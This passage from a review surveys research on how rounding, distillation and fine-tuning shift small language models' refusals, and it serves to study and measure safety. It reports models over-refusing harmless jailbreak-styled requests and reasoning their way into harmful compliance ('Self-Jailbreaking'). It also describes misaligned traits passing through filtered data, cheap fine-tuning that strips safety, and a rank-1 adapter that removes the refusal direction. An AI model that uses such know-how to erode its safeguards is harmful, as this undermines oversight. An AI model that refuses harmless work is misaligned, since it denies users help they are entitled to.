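When the opening was supplied, the judge rated 24.2 percent of 4-bit Qwen 2.5 3B's replies as harmful, compared with 18.0 percent at full precision. Kaya's hand labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the gap between the two measures comes from the 128-token cap on each reply. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to deliver the harmful content before being cut off, whereas the judge tended to count only replies that contained the content itself. Both measures showed an increase for Qwen and no significant shift in the other two models.

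In the second setting, Llama 3.2 3B shifted in the opposite direction. It complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated from unrounded percentages. The 8-bit build complied 1.3 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear shift on these prompts. Qwen3 had complied 10 points more often on an earlier set of 200 prompts, but on the 400 new ones the rise was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. This is a good reason to distrust a large effect from one small prompt set.

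Llama's drop, an apparent improvement in safety, came with more refusals of harmless requests. Kaya gave the models 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. Its refusal rate on 250 plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The rounded model seems to refuse requests in the jailbreak style more often, without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This comparison was not part of the original plan, so it needs to be repeated.

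General loss of ability doesn't explain the two shifts either. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama's predictions worsened the least, but it had the largest shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit format based on very small floating-point numbers, worsened predictions the most in every model, yet it did not change Qwen 2.5's rate of harmful replies.

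### Imitation rounding errors

If a layer's original weights are *W* and the rounded weights decode to *Ŵ*, the rounding error is *E* = *Ŵ* − *W*. Kaya built 16-bit models by adding altered versions of *E* to the weights, then tested them in the setting where the actual rounded model's behavior had shifted. The figures are percentage-point changes in the rate of harmful or compliant replies.

| Version | What it keeps from the real error | Qwen 2.5 3B, opening supplied | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
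|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | Everything | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| *W* + *E* at 16 bits | Everything | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | The error values in each group of 64 weights | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise (three versions) | Only the size | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored, *W* − *E* | Size and pattern, with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
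| Half the error | Pattern and sign | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | Pattern and sign | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The 16-bit copy with the full error reproduces both shifts, so the 4-bit software didn't cause them. With the Gaussian versions, the shifts scatter around zero, so the size of the error isn't enough to explain them. The shuffled versions have the same mix of large and small errors, but assigned to different weights. In Qwen 2.5 their shifts also scatter around zero, so the mix isn't enough there either.

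The mirrored version tests for general fragility. If any step away from the trained weights had the same effect, a step in the opposite direction would too. Half the difference between the real and mirrored shifts is the part that reverses with the error, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. For Qwen 2.5, these are (6.2 + 3.0)/2 = 4.6 points and (6.2 − 3.0)/2 = 1.6 points. For Llama, they are −7.0 and −3.3 points. Neither mirrored build differs significantly from the original model, but each clearly differs from its real 4-bit counterpart.

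Compliance changes nearly in proportion to the size of the rounding error. At half size, the error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but had almost no effect on how well it predicted ordinary text. A vendor who tested only text prediction would probably miss the change.

Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error. The evidence supports this well for Qwen 2.5 but less well for Llama. All three shuffled Llama builds complied less, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. The average across all six random versions is close to zero only because the Gaussian ones shifted the other way. MXFP4 also lowered Llama's compliance by 16 points, even though the direction of its error is almost unrelated to that of the default build. Llama may generally tend to refuse more under certain kinds of error, with the details of the build determining how much more.

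Six random versions are a small sample. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports a similar control on multiple-choice questions, in which two draws of equally strong noise left the same 0.6-billion-weight model with accuracies of 38.6 and 33.4 percent. With only one draw, rounding could have looked better or worse than noise depending on which draw was used.

Other formats also suggest that the build matters. AWQ reproduced Qwen 2.5's shift, at +4.8 points, but not Llama's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, but a build of Qwen 2.5 that used the same 5 bits per weight with a different rounding scheme shifted by 4.1 points.

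### How close the model was to the other answer

A model's margin is the amount by which it prefers one choice to another, such as opening with a refusal over opening with agreement. In a simple picture, rounding changes the margin from *m* to *m* + *b* + *ε*, where *b* is a push shared by all prompts and *ε* is scatter that differs from prompt to prompt. If *b* is zero, prompts with margins near zero switch in both directions and the rate stays about the same; otherwise, more of them switch one way. That would account for both the 8-bit result and the two 4-bit shifts.

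If rounding adds no shared push, only normally distributed scatter of typical size *σ*, a decision at distance |*m*| from the boundary flips with probability Φ(−|*m*|/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision half a *σ* from the boundary flips 31 percent of the time, and a decision two *σ* away flips 2 percent of the time. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score answers so that developers can compare them. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89 to 100 percent of the flips occurred within two *σ* of the boundary. The formula worked poorly for some language models used as judges. It predicted that one rounded judge, based on Qwen 2.5 3B, would change 23.6 percent of its decisions, but the judge changed 37.6 percent, including many that had looked secure.

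Refusals don't fit the noise formula well either. As Kaya recounts, Muhammed Razan and Gademsetti Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors at the first token of a reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, though the refusals that broke were the most weakly held. Zekun Wu, Swati Dhiman and Adriano Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models and concluded that rounding shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that the amount of shrinkage depends on the kind of decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes this shrinkage as roughly linear. Multiplying every margin by 0.7 would not flip any decisions, because each margin would keep its sign, but a smaller push could then flip them.

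Margins are more useful for predicting which prompts will change than for predicting the direction of the change. When Kaya supplied the opening, Llama already complied with about 31 percent of the requests. Many of these prompts were close calls, and nearly a fifth of the labels changed at 4 bits, but the compliance rate didn't move. To predict the direction, a vendor would need to know *b* for a particular build, and nobody has shown how to determine it from the weights. *Bits or permutations?* describes an unsuccessful search for a statistic of the weights that would separate rounding from equally strong noise.

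### Why looking inside the model has not identified bad builds

A probe that reads the model's activations could, in principle, replace thousands of test replies. Checking whether the refusal direction has changed would not be enough, because it stayed nearly parallel to the original even in Kadadekar's worst builds. Cosine similarity measures only where the direction points. A build can keep the direction and still shift every prompt's activations along it, or change how later layers respond to the same activations.

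Kaya therefore measured how far the activations lie along the direction just before the reply begins. In Qwen 2.5, the 4-bit build moved them 0.80 units away from refusal, and the mirrored build moved them 0.13 units toward it, as expected. But a Gaussian build moved them 0.66 units away from refusal without becoming more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build moved them further, by 1.42 units, with no clear change in behavior. Across 15 builds, the correlation between this measure and compliance was −0.44, which could be chance. In Llama, it was −0.54 across 14 builds and barely significant. The Llama build with twice the error had the largest drop in compliance, yet it moved the activations away from refusal.

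Other probes did no better. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which gives a fuller account of Kadadekar's probes, found that AWQ made models less certain of the first token and GPTQ made them more certain, yet both produced builds that lost refusals. Kadadekar also identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true in good and bad builds alike. The tests could have missed a useful probe, since they covered only 11 compressed builds, most of them bad.

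Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, are more hopeful. Their method estimates which words a model is ready to produce just before it replies, counts those related to danger or refusal, and checks whether dangerous prompts evoke more of them than harmless prompts that sound alarming. They report that it distinguishes models with strong internal safety mechanisms from those with weak ones, and detects different effects at 8 and 4 bits. But it measures whether a model recognizes danger, and as they acknowledge, a model can recognize danger and help anyway. They also check their scores against actual replies.

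A probe also averages over many prompts, while a shift in the refusal rate comes mostly from the few prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying. Those few can cross the boundary without noticeably changing the average.

### The conflict over Llama 3.2 3B

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their results seem to conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in both the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kaya's AWQ build complied with about as many jailbreaks as the original model, and the GPTQ build's compliance rate was 5.2 points lower. Neither study found a clear change with Q4_K_M, so the conflict is limited to AWQ and GPTQ, the formats that use calibration data.

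The most likely cause is a difference in the builds. Kadadekar made them with the programs AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, while Kaya used the Mac software's own versions of both methods. Files made by different programs can share the name "GPTQ" but have different rounding errors, and those errors were what mattered in Kaya's controls. A build can also fail outright, and Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen 2.5 3B because it was so badly broken.

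The prompts also differed. Kadadekar's tests included plainly worded harmful requests, most of which a safety-trained model refuses, so its refusal rate has far more room to fall than to rise. When Kaya used plain requests with no opening supplied, full-precision Llama complied with only 6.4 percent. It complied with 45 percent of the jailbreaks, which left ample room for change in either direction. Kaya did not test the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama on plain requests, so they might have refused less often there too.

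Finally, Kadadekar measured losses of refusal while Kaya measured changes in compliance, so a useless reply that neither refuses nor helps would count only in Kadadekar's figures. Kadadekar also appears to have identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases. Abbas and colleagues show how such a search can create a false effect if its error rate changes with the rounding. An error rate that stays the same can only shrink a real change. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests both before and after rounding, but the search recognizes 90 percent of the refusals before and only 70 percent after. The measured refusal rate would fall from 72 to 56 percent although the model refuses just as often.

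Something like this may have happened, because the builds that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's study also gave longer refusals with more varied wording. It probably isn't the full explanation, because both Llama builds kept their "hidden danger" label when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Running both sets of files on both sets of prompts, with one judge for all the replies, would show how much each difference contributes.

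## What a small model inherits when it is trained on a larger one

Rounding changes a model's weights slightly, without regard to what the model writes. Distillation changes the weights of a small model, the student, through further training, so the result depends on the training data. Distillation also makes a loss of safety harder to define. A student that refuses less than its larger teacher may never have learned to refuse, so a loss has to be measured against the student's own behavior before distillation.

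### What the student learns to match

In the classic form of distillation, the student and the teacher read the same text and each predicts the next token at every position. The training algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = (1 − *α*) × cross-entropy + *α* × divergence

The cross-entropy is −ln *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability the student gave to *y*, the token that comes next. The divergence compares the student's probabilities *q* with the teacher's *p*. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens, and is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get.

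Suppose the reference answer to a harmless question begins with "The". The teacher gives "The" a probability of 0.6, "A" 0.3 and "I" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the divergence is 0.12. With *α* at 0.5, the loss is their average, about 0.41. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the reference answer, at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so training pushes "I" down from 0.3 toward 0.05. That is right for this question, but "I" also opens most refusals, and if the data contains no harmful requests, the student isn't trained on when to start with "I".

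Companies that sell access to a model often hide its probabilities, so outsiders can't compute the divergence and instead collect the teacher's finished answers. They train the student on those answers with cross-entropy alone, which researchers call response-based distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes.

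Neither part of the loss measures safety. Apart from a disputed effect described below, a student can learn refusal from its teacher only if the training includes requests that the teacher refuses.

### Harmless tasks for a student that already refuses

Many small models have already had safety training when a larger model is distilled into them. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three such students, each from a larger teacher in the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They set *α* to 0.5 and trained an adapter instead of all the weights. The figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after distillation, on four sets of harmful requests.

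| Student (teacher) | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.0 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 8.8 | 26.7 → 30.9 | 12.2 → 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Gemma 2 9B) | 0 → 4.0 | 1.5 → 6.5 | 16.0 → 51.4 | 11.6 → 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 0 → 5.9 | 2.8 → 11.0 | 36.3 → 41.0 | 17.7 → 30.8 |

All 12 rates rose, but by very different amounts. Llama's rose by 28 points on HarmBench and only 4 on SORRY-Bench. The two benchmarks use different judge models, which may explain part of the gap, and no person checked the labels.

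The teacher doesn't seem to have caused most of this. Budathoki's group also trained each student on the same data without a teacher, equivalent to setting *α* to zero. Without the teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 53.2 percent, slightly higher than with it, and Qwen's rate on HarmBench was 31.9 percent. The teacher clearly raised the rates only on HarmBench, where Llama's was 39.8 percent with the teacher and 22.5 without, and Gemma's was 19.6 with and 13.3 without. A safety-trained model can evidently lose refusals through almost any further training on harmless tasks.

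Budathoki and colleagues' main conclusion is that the damage comes mainly from the student's chat template, the special tokens that mark who is speaking in a conversation. The results above come from training with the template. When both models saw plain text instead, the losses were usually smaller. To test whether the student's template was responsible, they gave the student and the teacher different formats.

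| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama on HarmBench (%) | Gemma on SORRY-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Chat template | Plain text | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Plain text | Chat template | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.8 | 19.2 |

The large losses appear when the teacher and student use the same format, and for Llama that includes when both use plain text. These numbers don't support the conclusion that the student's template drives the loss, because a student with the template stays within about 2 points of where it started when the teacher sees plain text. For Llama, giving the student the template raises the rate by 28 points when the teacher also has it and lowers it by 16 points when the teacher doesn't.

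It is unclear why a mismatch should protect refusals. The student might learn less because the teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide when the teacher reads a different format. The comparison lists only safety scores, so it can't rule this out. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training on plain text and deploying with the template. That kept Qwen at 17.8 percent on HarmBench but would have more than doubled Llama's rate.

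Distillation also moved the refusal direction much more than rounding does. With the chat template, its cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama, while even Kadadekar's worst rounded builds stayed above 0.97. But Llama's plain-text student also stayed at 0.97 while its HarmBench rate rose by 17.6 points, so, as with rounding, an intact direction does not show that safety behavior survived.

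Some developers combine distillation with pruning, cutting a model down and then training what remains to imitate the original. Von Rad and colleagues tested two such versions of Llama 3.1 8B made with NVIDIA's Minitron method, which removes half the network before distillation. They kept 92 and 95 percent of the original's score on knowledge tests, but only 86 and 84 percent of its safety score and less than half of its score for following instructions. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B made with Low-Rank Clone, a gentler form of pruning, kept 92 percent on knowledge and 72 percent on safety, the lowest safety result of any compressed Qwen in the study. Imitating the original did not reliably restore its refusals, though the exact percentages are not very reliable because these scores include the doubtful jailbreak ratings discussed earlier.

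### Copying a teacher's refusals

If harmless data give a student model no refusals to learn from, a developer could add refusals from a safe teacher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* and found that it made the student less safe.

The researchers gave about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained adapters for three open models on its answers. They then tested the trained models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. Six of those languages, including Swahili, were not in the training data. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the test prompts. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

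| Student | Before (%) | Trained on all answers (%) | Trained on simple refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's did not differ significantly from zero. The unsafe share also rose in larger students, by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B. Training all of Gemma's weights gave almost the same result as training an adapter, 19.8 percent, so the adapter did not cause the increase.

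Max Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may add up. The first is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. A different judge model classed 57 percent of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject while trying to stay harmless. Imitating boundary answers may teach a student to engage with dangerous requests but not where to stop. They also suspect that students amplify a teacher's rare failures, and that narrow training erases earlier safety training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

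The last column of the table is the best evidence on these causes. When trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it did when trained on all the answers. This suggests that the data was a cause, but it doesn't single out the boundary answers, because the smaller set also left out the roughly 10 percent of answers in neither class and gave the students less training overall. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Llama forgot about as much grade-school mathematics in both cases but became safer only when trained on simple refusals. Its mathematics score fell from 70.4 percent to 62.6 after training on all the answers and to 61.5 after training on simple refusals. No experiment isolated the effect of amplifying the teacher's failures.

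Part of the increase also came from the student learning enough Swahili to give unsafe answers. Before distillation, Qwen3 gave irrelevant or garbled replies to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts. Distillation reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about the same amount.

Blunt refusals have worked elsewhere too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which short, templated refusals restored a reasoning model's safety but substantially weakened its reasoning. *SafeSteer* (2026) used an even blunter teacher, a model whose activations were altered until it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students in four model families learned safety from such teachers by on-policy distillation without copying the over-refusal.

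On-policy training, in which the student trains on its own replies, may itself be an advantage. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares it with training on the teacher's replies. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose training included safety data as early as pretraining, and the student was SmolLM2-1.7B. The student resisted attacks better when it trained on its own replies. Training on the teacher's replies could even leave it less resistant than ordinary safety training would have. A plausible reason is that a student trained only on its teacher's careful answers gets no practice at recovering when its own reply starts badly.

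### Copying a teacher's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often create small reasoning models by training them on a large model's chains. In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, to train six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that R1 had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model for safety. Nobody has documented any safety training for the six smaller models.

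The telecommunications company China Unicom tested all six in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares them with ordinary chat models of the same families and sizes. On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four students scored 3.5 to 9.8 points lower and two scored higher. All six did worse on questions about discrimination, one of them by 25 points. But when the models responded to risky questions in their own words, the share of harmful replies fell in four students, by up to 8.6 points, and rose in the other two only from zero to about 1 percent. The researchers describe an overall decline in safety, which fits the multiple-choice scores better than the replies.

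The comparison may also be slightly off. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the starting points of two students as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the names of versions without post-training. China Unicom compared them with the "Instruct" versions, which have it. If the students began without safety training, they didn't lose any, but picked up whatever caution was in R1's 800,000 outputs.

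In English, the students inherited little safety behavior. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gave harmful answers to 27 and 51 percent of 70 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. In nearly all their chains of reasoning, they began by accepting the task, with words like "Okay, so I need to figure out". Two other 1.5-billion-weight models from the R1 family, STAR1 and RealSafe, had also learned from examples of reasoning about safety. Across 12 kinds of attack, the average success rate was 6.7 percent against STAR1 and 1.6 percent against RealSafe, compared with 28.9 percent against the plain student of the same size. All three models have related teachers, so the safety examples are the likely reason for the difference.

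Those examples may not teach a general understanding of harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the 7-billion-weight student, one of them trained with the STAR-1 data. Both refused every harmful request that appeared directly in a long text, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece the request together from fragments.

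Training on reasoning data can also make a safety-trained model less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained further on mathematical reasoning, is much more likely to comply with harmful requests than the model it came from. In one chain of thought, the model identified an ethical problem in the fifth and sixth sentences, but by the twentieth it had reasoned that the request was less harmful, and it then complied. The mathematical data contained nothing harmful, but it had trained the model to keep working on a problem until it reached an answer.

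A small reasoning model can apparently still refuse harmful prompts well after distillation. Qwen3 8B learned to reason from a much larger Qwen3 model, partly through on-policy distillation and without reinforcement learning. In Max Zhang's tests, before any further training, it gave unsafe answers to 2.7 percent of harmful prompts in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, compared with 8.6 percent for Llama 3 8B. The base developer's choice of training data probably matters more than the training method.

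### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that filtering the training data doesn't always keep out a teacher's bad habits. They told a model to prefer owls, had it write nothing but sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

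Harmful tendencies passed to students the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models behave badly in general, and used it as a teacher. They removed numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control students. Some of these answers called for crime or violence. When students were trained on filtered solutions to math problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

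The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched starting weights, and a short calculation shows why. If training moves the teacher's weights by a small step *d*, its outputs on any text change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights that tries to match those outputs will move its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the student's step points partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, even if the text is unrelated to what the teacher learned. A student with different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be after full training.

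König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a student model's refusals weaken when its teacher's have been suppressed. They suppressed the refusal direction in a teacher by varying amounts, collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained an unaltered copy of the same model on them. At the strongest setting, the Qwen 2.5 7B teacher's compliance with harmful requests rose from 4 to 92 percent. Its student complied with 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for a control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers. The transfer ratio is the student's increase divided by the teacher's, (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Llama 2 7B student complied with only 5 percent of harmful requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent, but with 33 percent when its teacher complied with 97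 percent.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge how general this effect is. They trained students on number sequences with different kinds of adapters. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. One Qwen student named the wolf as its favorite animal 50 percent of the time with the system prompt from its training and 13 percent without it, close to the original model's 9 percent.

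The effect may not be just an artifact, since Cloud's group also produced it in a small image classifier without any adapter. It is fragile, but vendors would ordinarily meet its conditions, because a company that trains a LoRA adapter with its product's system prompt will normally ship the two together. If the training data came from an altered copy of the same model, such as a downloaded "uncensored" version, König's results are a reason to test refusals even when every example looks harmless. König's student models also used LoRA adapters, so the same numbers may not hold for full training.

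*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) comes closer to real products by studying agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Training on filtered data from unsafe teachers raised students' unsafe behavior by 34 points in one setting and by 20 points over a matched control in another, while scores on general tests barely changed. Results varied widely between training runs, so a single clean result would not have been strong evidence of safety.

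*Imprinting* (2026) reports a transfer between model families, which shared starting weights can't easily explain. Its teacher is a version of Qwen3 32B that accepts harm more readily, and its students include Granite 4.1 8B. The students stayed less inclined to avoid harm than students of the ordinary Qwen3, even after the researchers had the answers rewritten and filtered out the tokens on which the teachers' predictions differed. Later training to prefer better answers over worse ones did not close the gap. The teacher's acceptance of harm may have shown in the content of its answers, in which case a better filter might catch it.

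### Whether small size itself lowers resistance

Distilled models are usually small, so a vendor might blame their failures on size. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test, first posted in March 2025 and expanded in November 2026. It covers 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion weights, all free to download. On average across the attacks, 61 percent of the models gave harmful answers more than 40 percent of the time. Over a third answered more than half of the harmful questions asked plainly.

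Yet size explained almost none of the differences. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average attack success rate was 0.11, where 1 would mean that larger models were always easier to attack and 0 that size made no difference. Training could matter much more. One of two MiniCPM versions with 2 billion weights had an extra stage of training on people's preferences between answers. That version answered 46 percent of the plain harmful questions, compared with 19 percent for the version without the extra stage.

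Larger models seemed to resist plain requests better than much smaller models from the same family. StableLM 2 answered 76 percent of the plain questions at 1.6 billion weights and 19 percent at 12 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 36 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 23 percent at 4 billion and 20 percent at 14 billion. But averaged over all the attacks, the success rate was about 41 percent for both the 4 billion and 14 billion Qwen3 models. With only 70 questions, gaps of a few points mean little, and developers of base models rarely change a model's size without also changing its training.

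The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it does not cover Gemma 4. The 2025 models are not always safer than older ones. Phi-4-mini had an average attack success rate of 27.5 percent, lower than the 33 to 37 percent of the three Phi-3 models. Gemma 3 1B had a rate of 38.8 percent, slightly higher than the 34.9 percent of Gemma 1.1 2B.

Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest models, had the lowest average, 20.1 percent. Two elaborate jailbreaks never worked on it, although it answered 13 percent of the plain questions. Wang and colleagues found that weak models often reply to complicated prompts with something irrelevant, which is scored as resistance. Across the 59 models, those with higher scores on the MMLU exam tended to give fewer harmful answers to plain requests (a correlation of −0.71) but to be more vulnerable to Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over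 several turns (+0.54). A vendor that replaces a weak model with a more capable one of the same size could therefore see fewer harmful answers to plain requests but more successful multi-turn attacks.

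## What vendor fine-tuning and customization change

A vendor can weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless examples, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models then gave harmful answers more often to requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit.

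Deliberate attacks did more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers cost less than 20 cents and made the model follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first, had a similar effect. But Qi and colleagues were especially concerned about well-meaning vendors, such as one that turns a chat model into a tutor for high school students and assumes that the original safety training will carry over.

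Later experiments, however, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more harmful, make it less harmful or leave it about the same. Some of the largest reported increases in harmfulness are errors by the judge.

### Which kinds of customization change the weights

The simplest way to customize a model is to write a system prompt, such as an instruction to act as a cooking assistant. A vendor can also retrieve documents and place them in the prompt. Both methods can change the model's behavior without changing its weights. In Qi's tests, the same original model had different harmfulness scores under different system prompts.

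Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the vendor's example answers more likely. As in distillation, if the training data contains no harmful requests, the training doesn't reward the model for refusing them.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It needs a lot of memory because, as Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, the training program has to store three extra values for each weight. Most vendors with modest hardware use a LoRA adapter instead, so a layer whose original weights form the matrix *W* computes with

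*W* + *BA*

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns and the adapter has rank *k*, then *B* has *m* rows and *k* columns, and *A* has *k* rows and *n* columns. The vendor trains *k*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B includes an attention query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a value matrix of 1,024 by 4,096. Rank-16 adapters add 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights for the query matrix and 16 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 81,920 for the value matrix. The total, 212,992, is about 1 percent of the 21 million weights in the two original matrices. Across the model's 32 layers, the adapters add 6.8 million weights, less than 0.1 percent of the whole model.

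An adapter this small can still remove refusals. Removing the refusal direction *r* from an activation *h* gives *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*. If a matrix *W* produces that activation from an input *x*, so that *h* = *Wx*, the result equals (*W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*)*x*. This is a rank-1 LoRA update with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W*. Removing the direction everywhere would take one such rank-1 update for each matrix that adds to the activations. The number of weights in an adapter is therefore a poor guide to how much safety behavior it can change.

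Once the adapter is trained, the vendor can keep it separate, as Apple does, or merge it by computing *W* + *BA* and storing the result as an ordinary matrix. At full precision, both versions should behave almost identically. (People also use "merging" for averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, which produces a new model with behavior of its own.)

Rounding the weights after merging in an adapter can erase the adapter's changes or enlarge them. In the earlier 4-bit example, the weight 0.31 had the code 6 and came back as 0.33. If an adapter raises that weight to 0.32, the code stays 6 and the change disappears. If it lowers the weight to 0.30, the code becomes 5 and the weight comes back as 0.275, so a change of 0.01 becomes a change of 0.055. If a vendor tests the adapter on the full-precision model and then merges and rounds, those tests don't cover the rounded build it ships.

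### The same recipe, different refusals

A single fine-tuning run is weak evidence of how a training recipe affects safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

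Every combination made the model comply more often, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, one copy of Llama complied with 73 percent of the requests and another with 82 percent, a difference of about 40 requests. The results also varied when Fraser's group tested the same model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and this variation was generally larger after fine-tuning. A vendor who trains and tests only once could easily mistake a chance result for evidence that its fine-tuning method is safe.

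Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training content or the training process made the models more harmful. They had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, the model became safer after one pass, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the original answers probably caused most of the increase in harmfulness.

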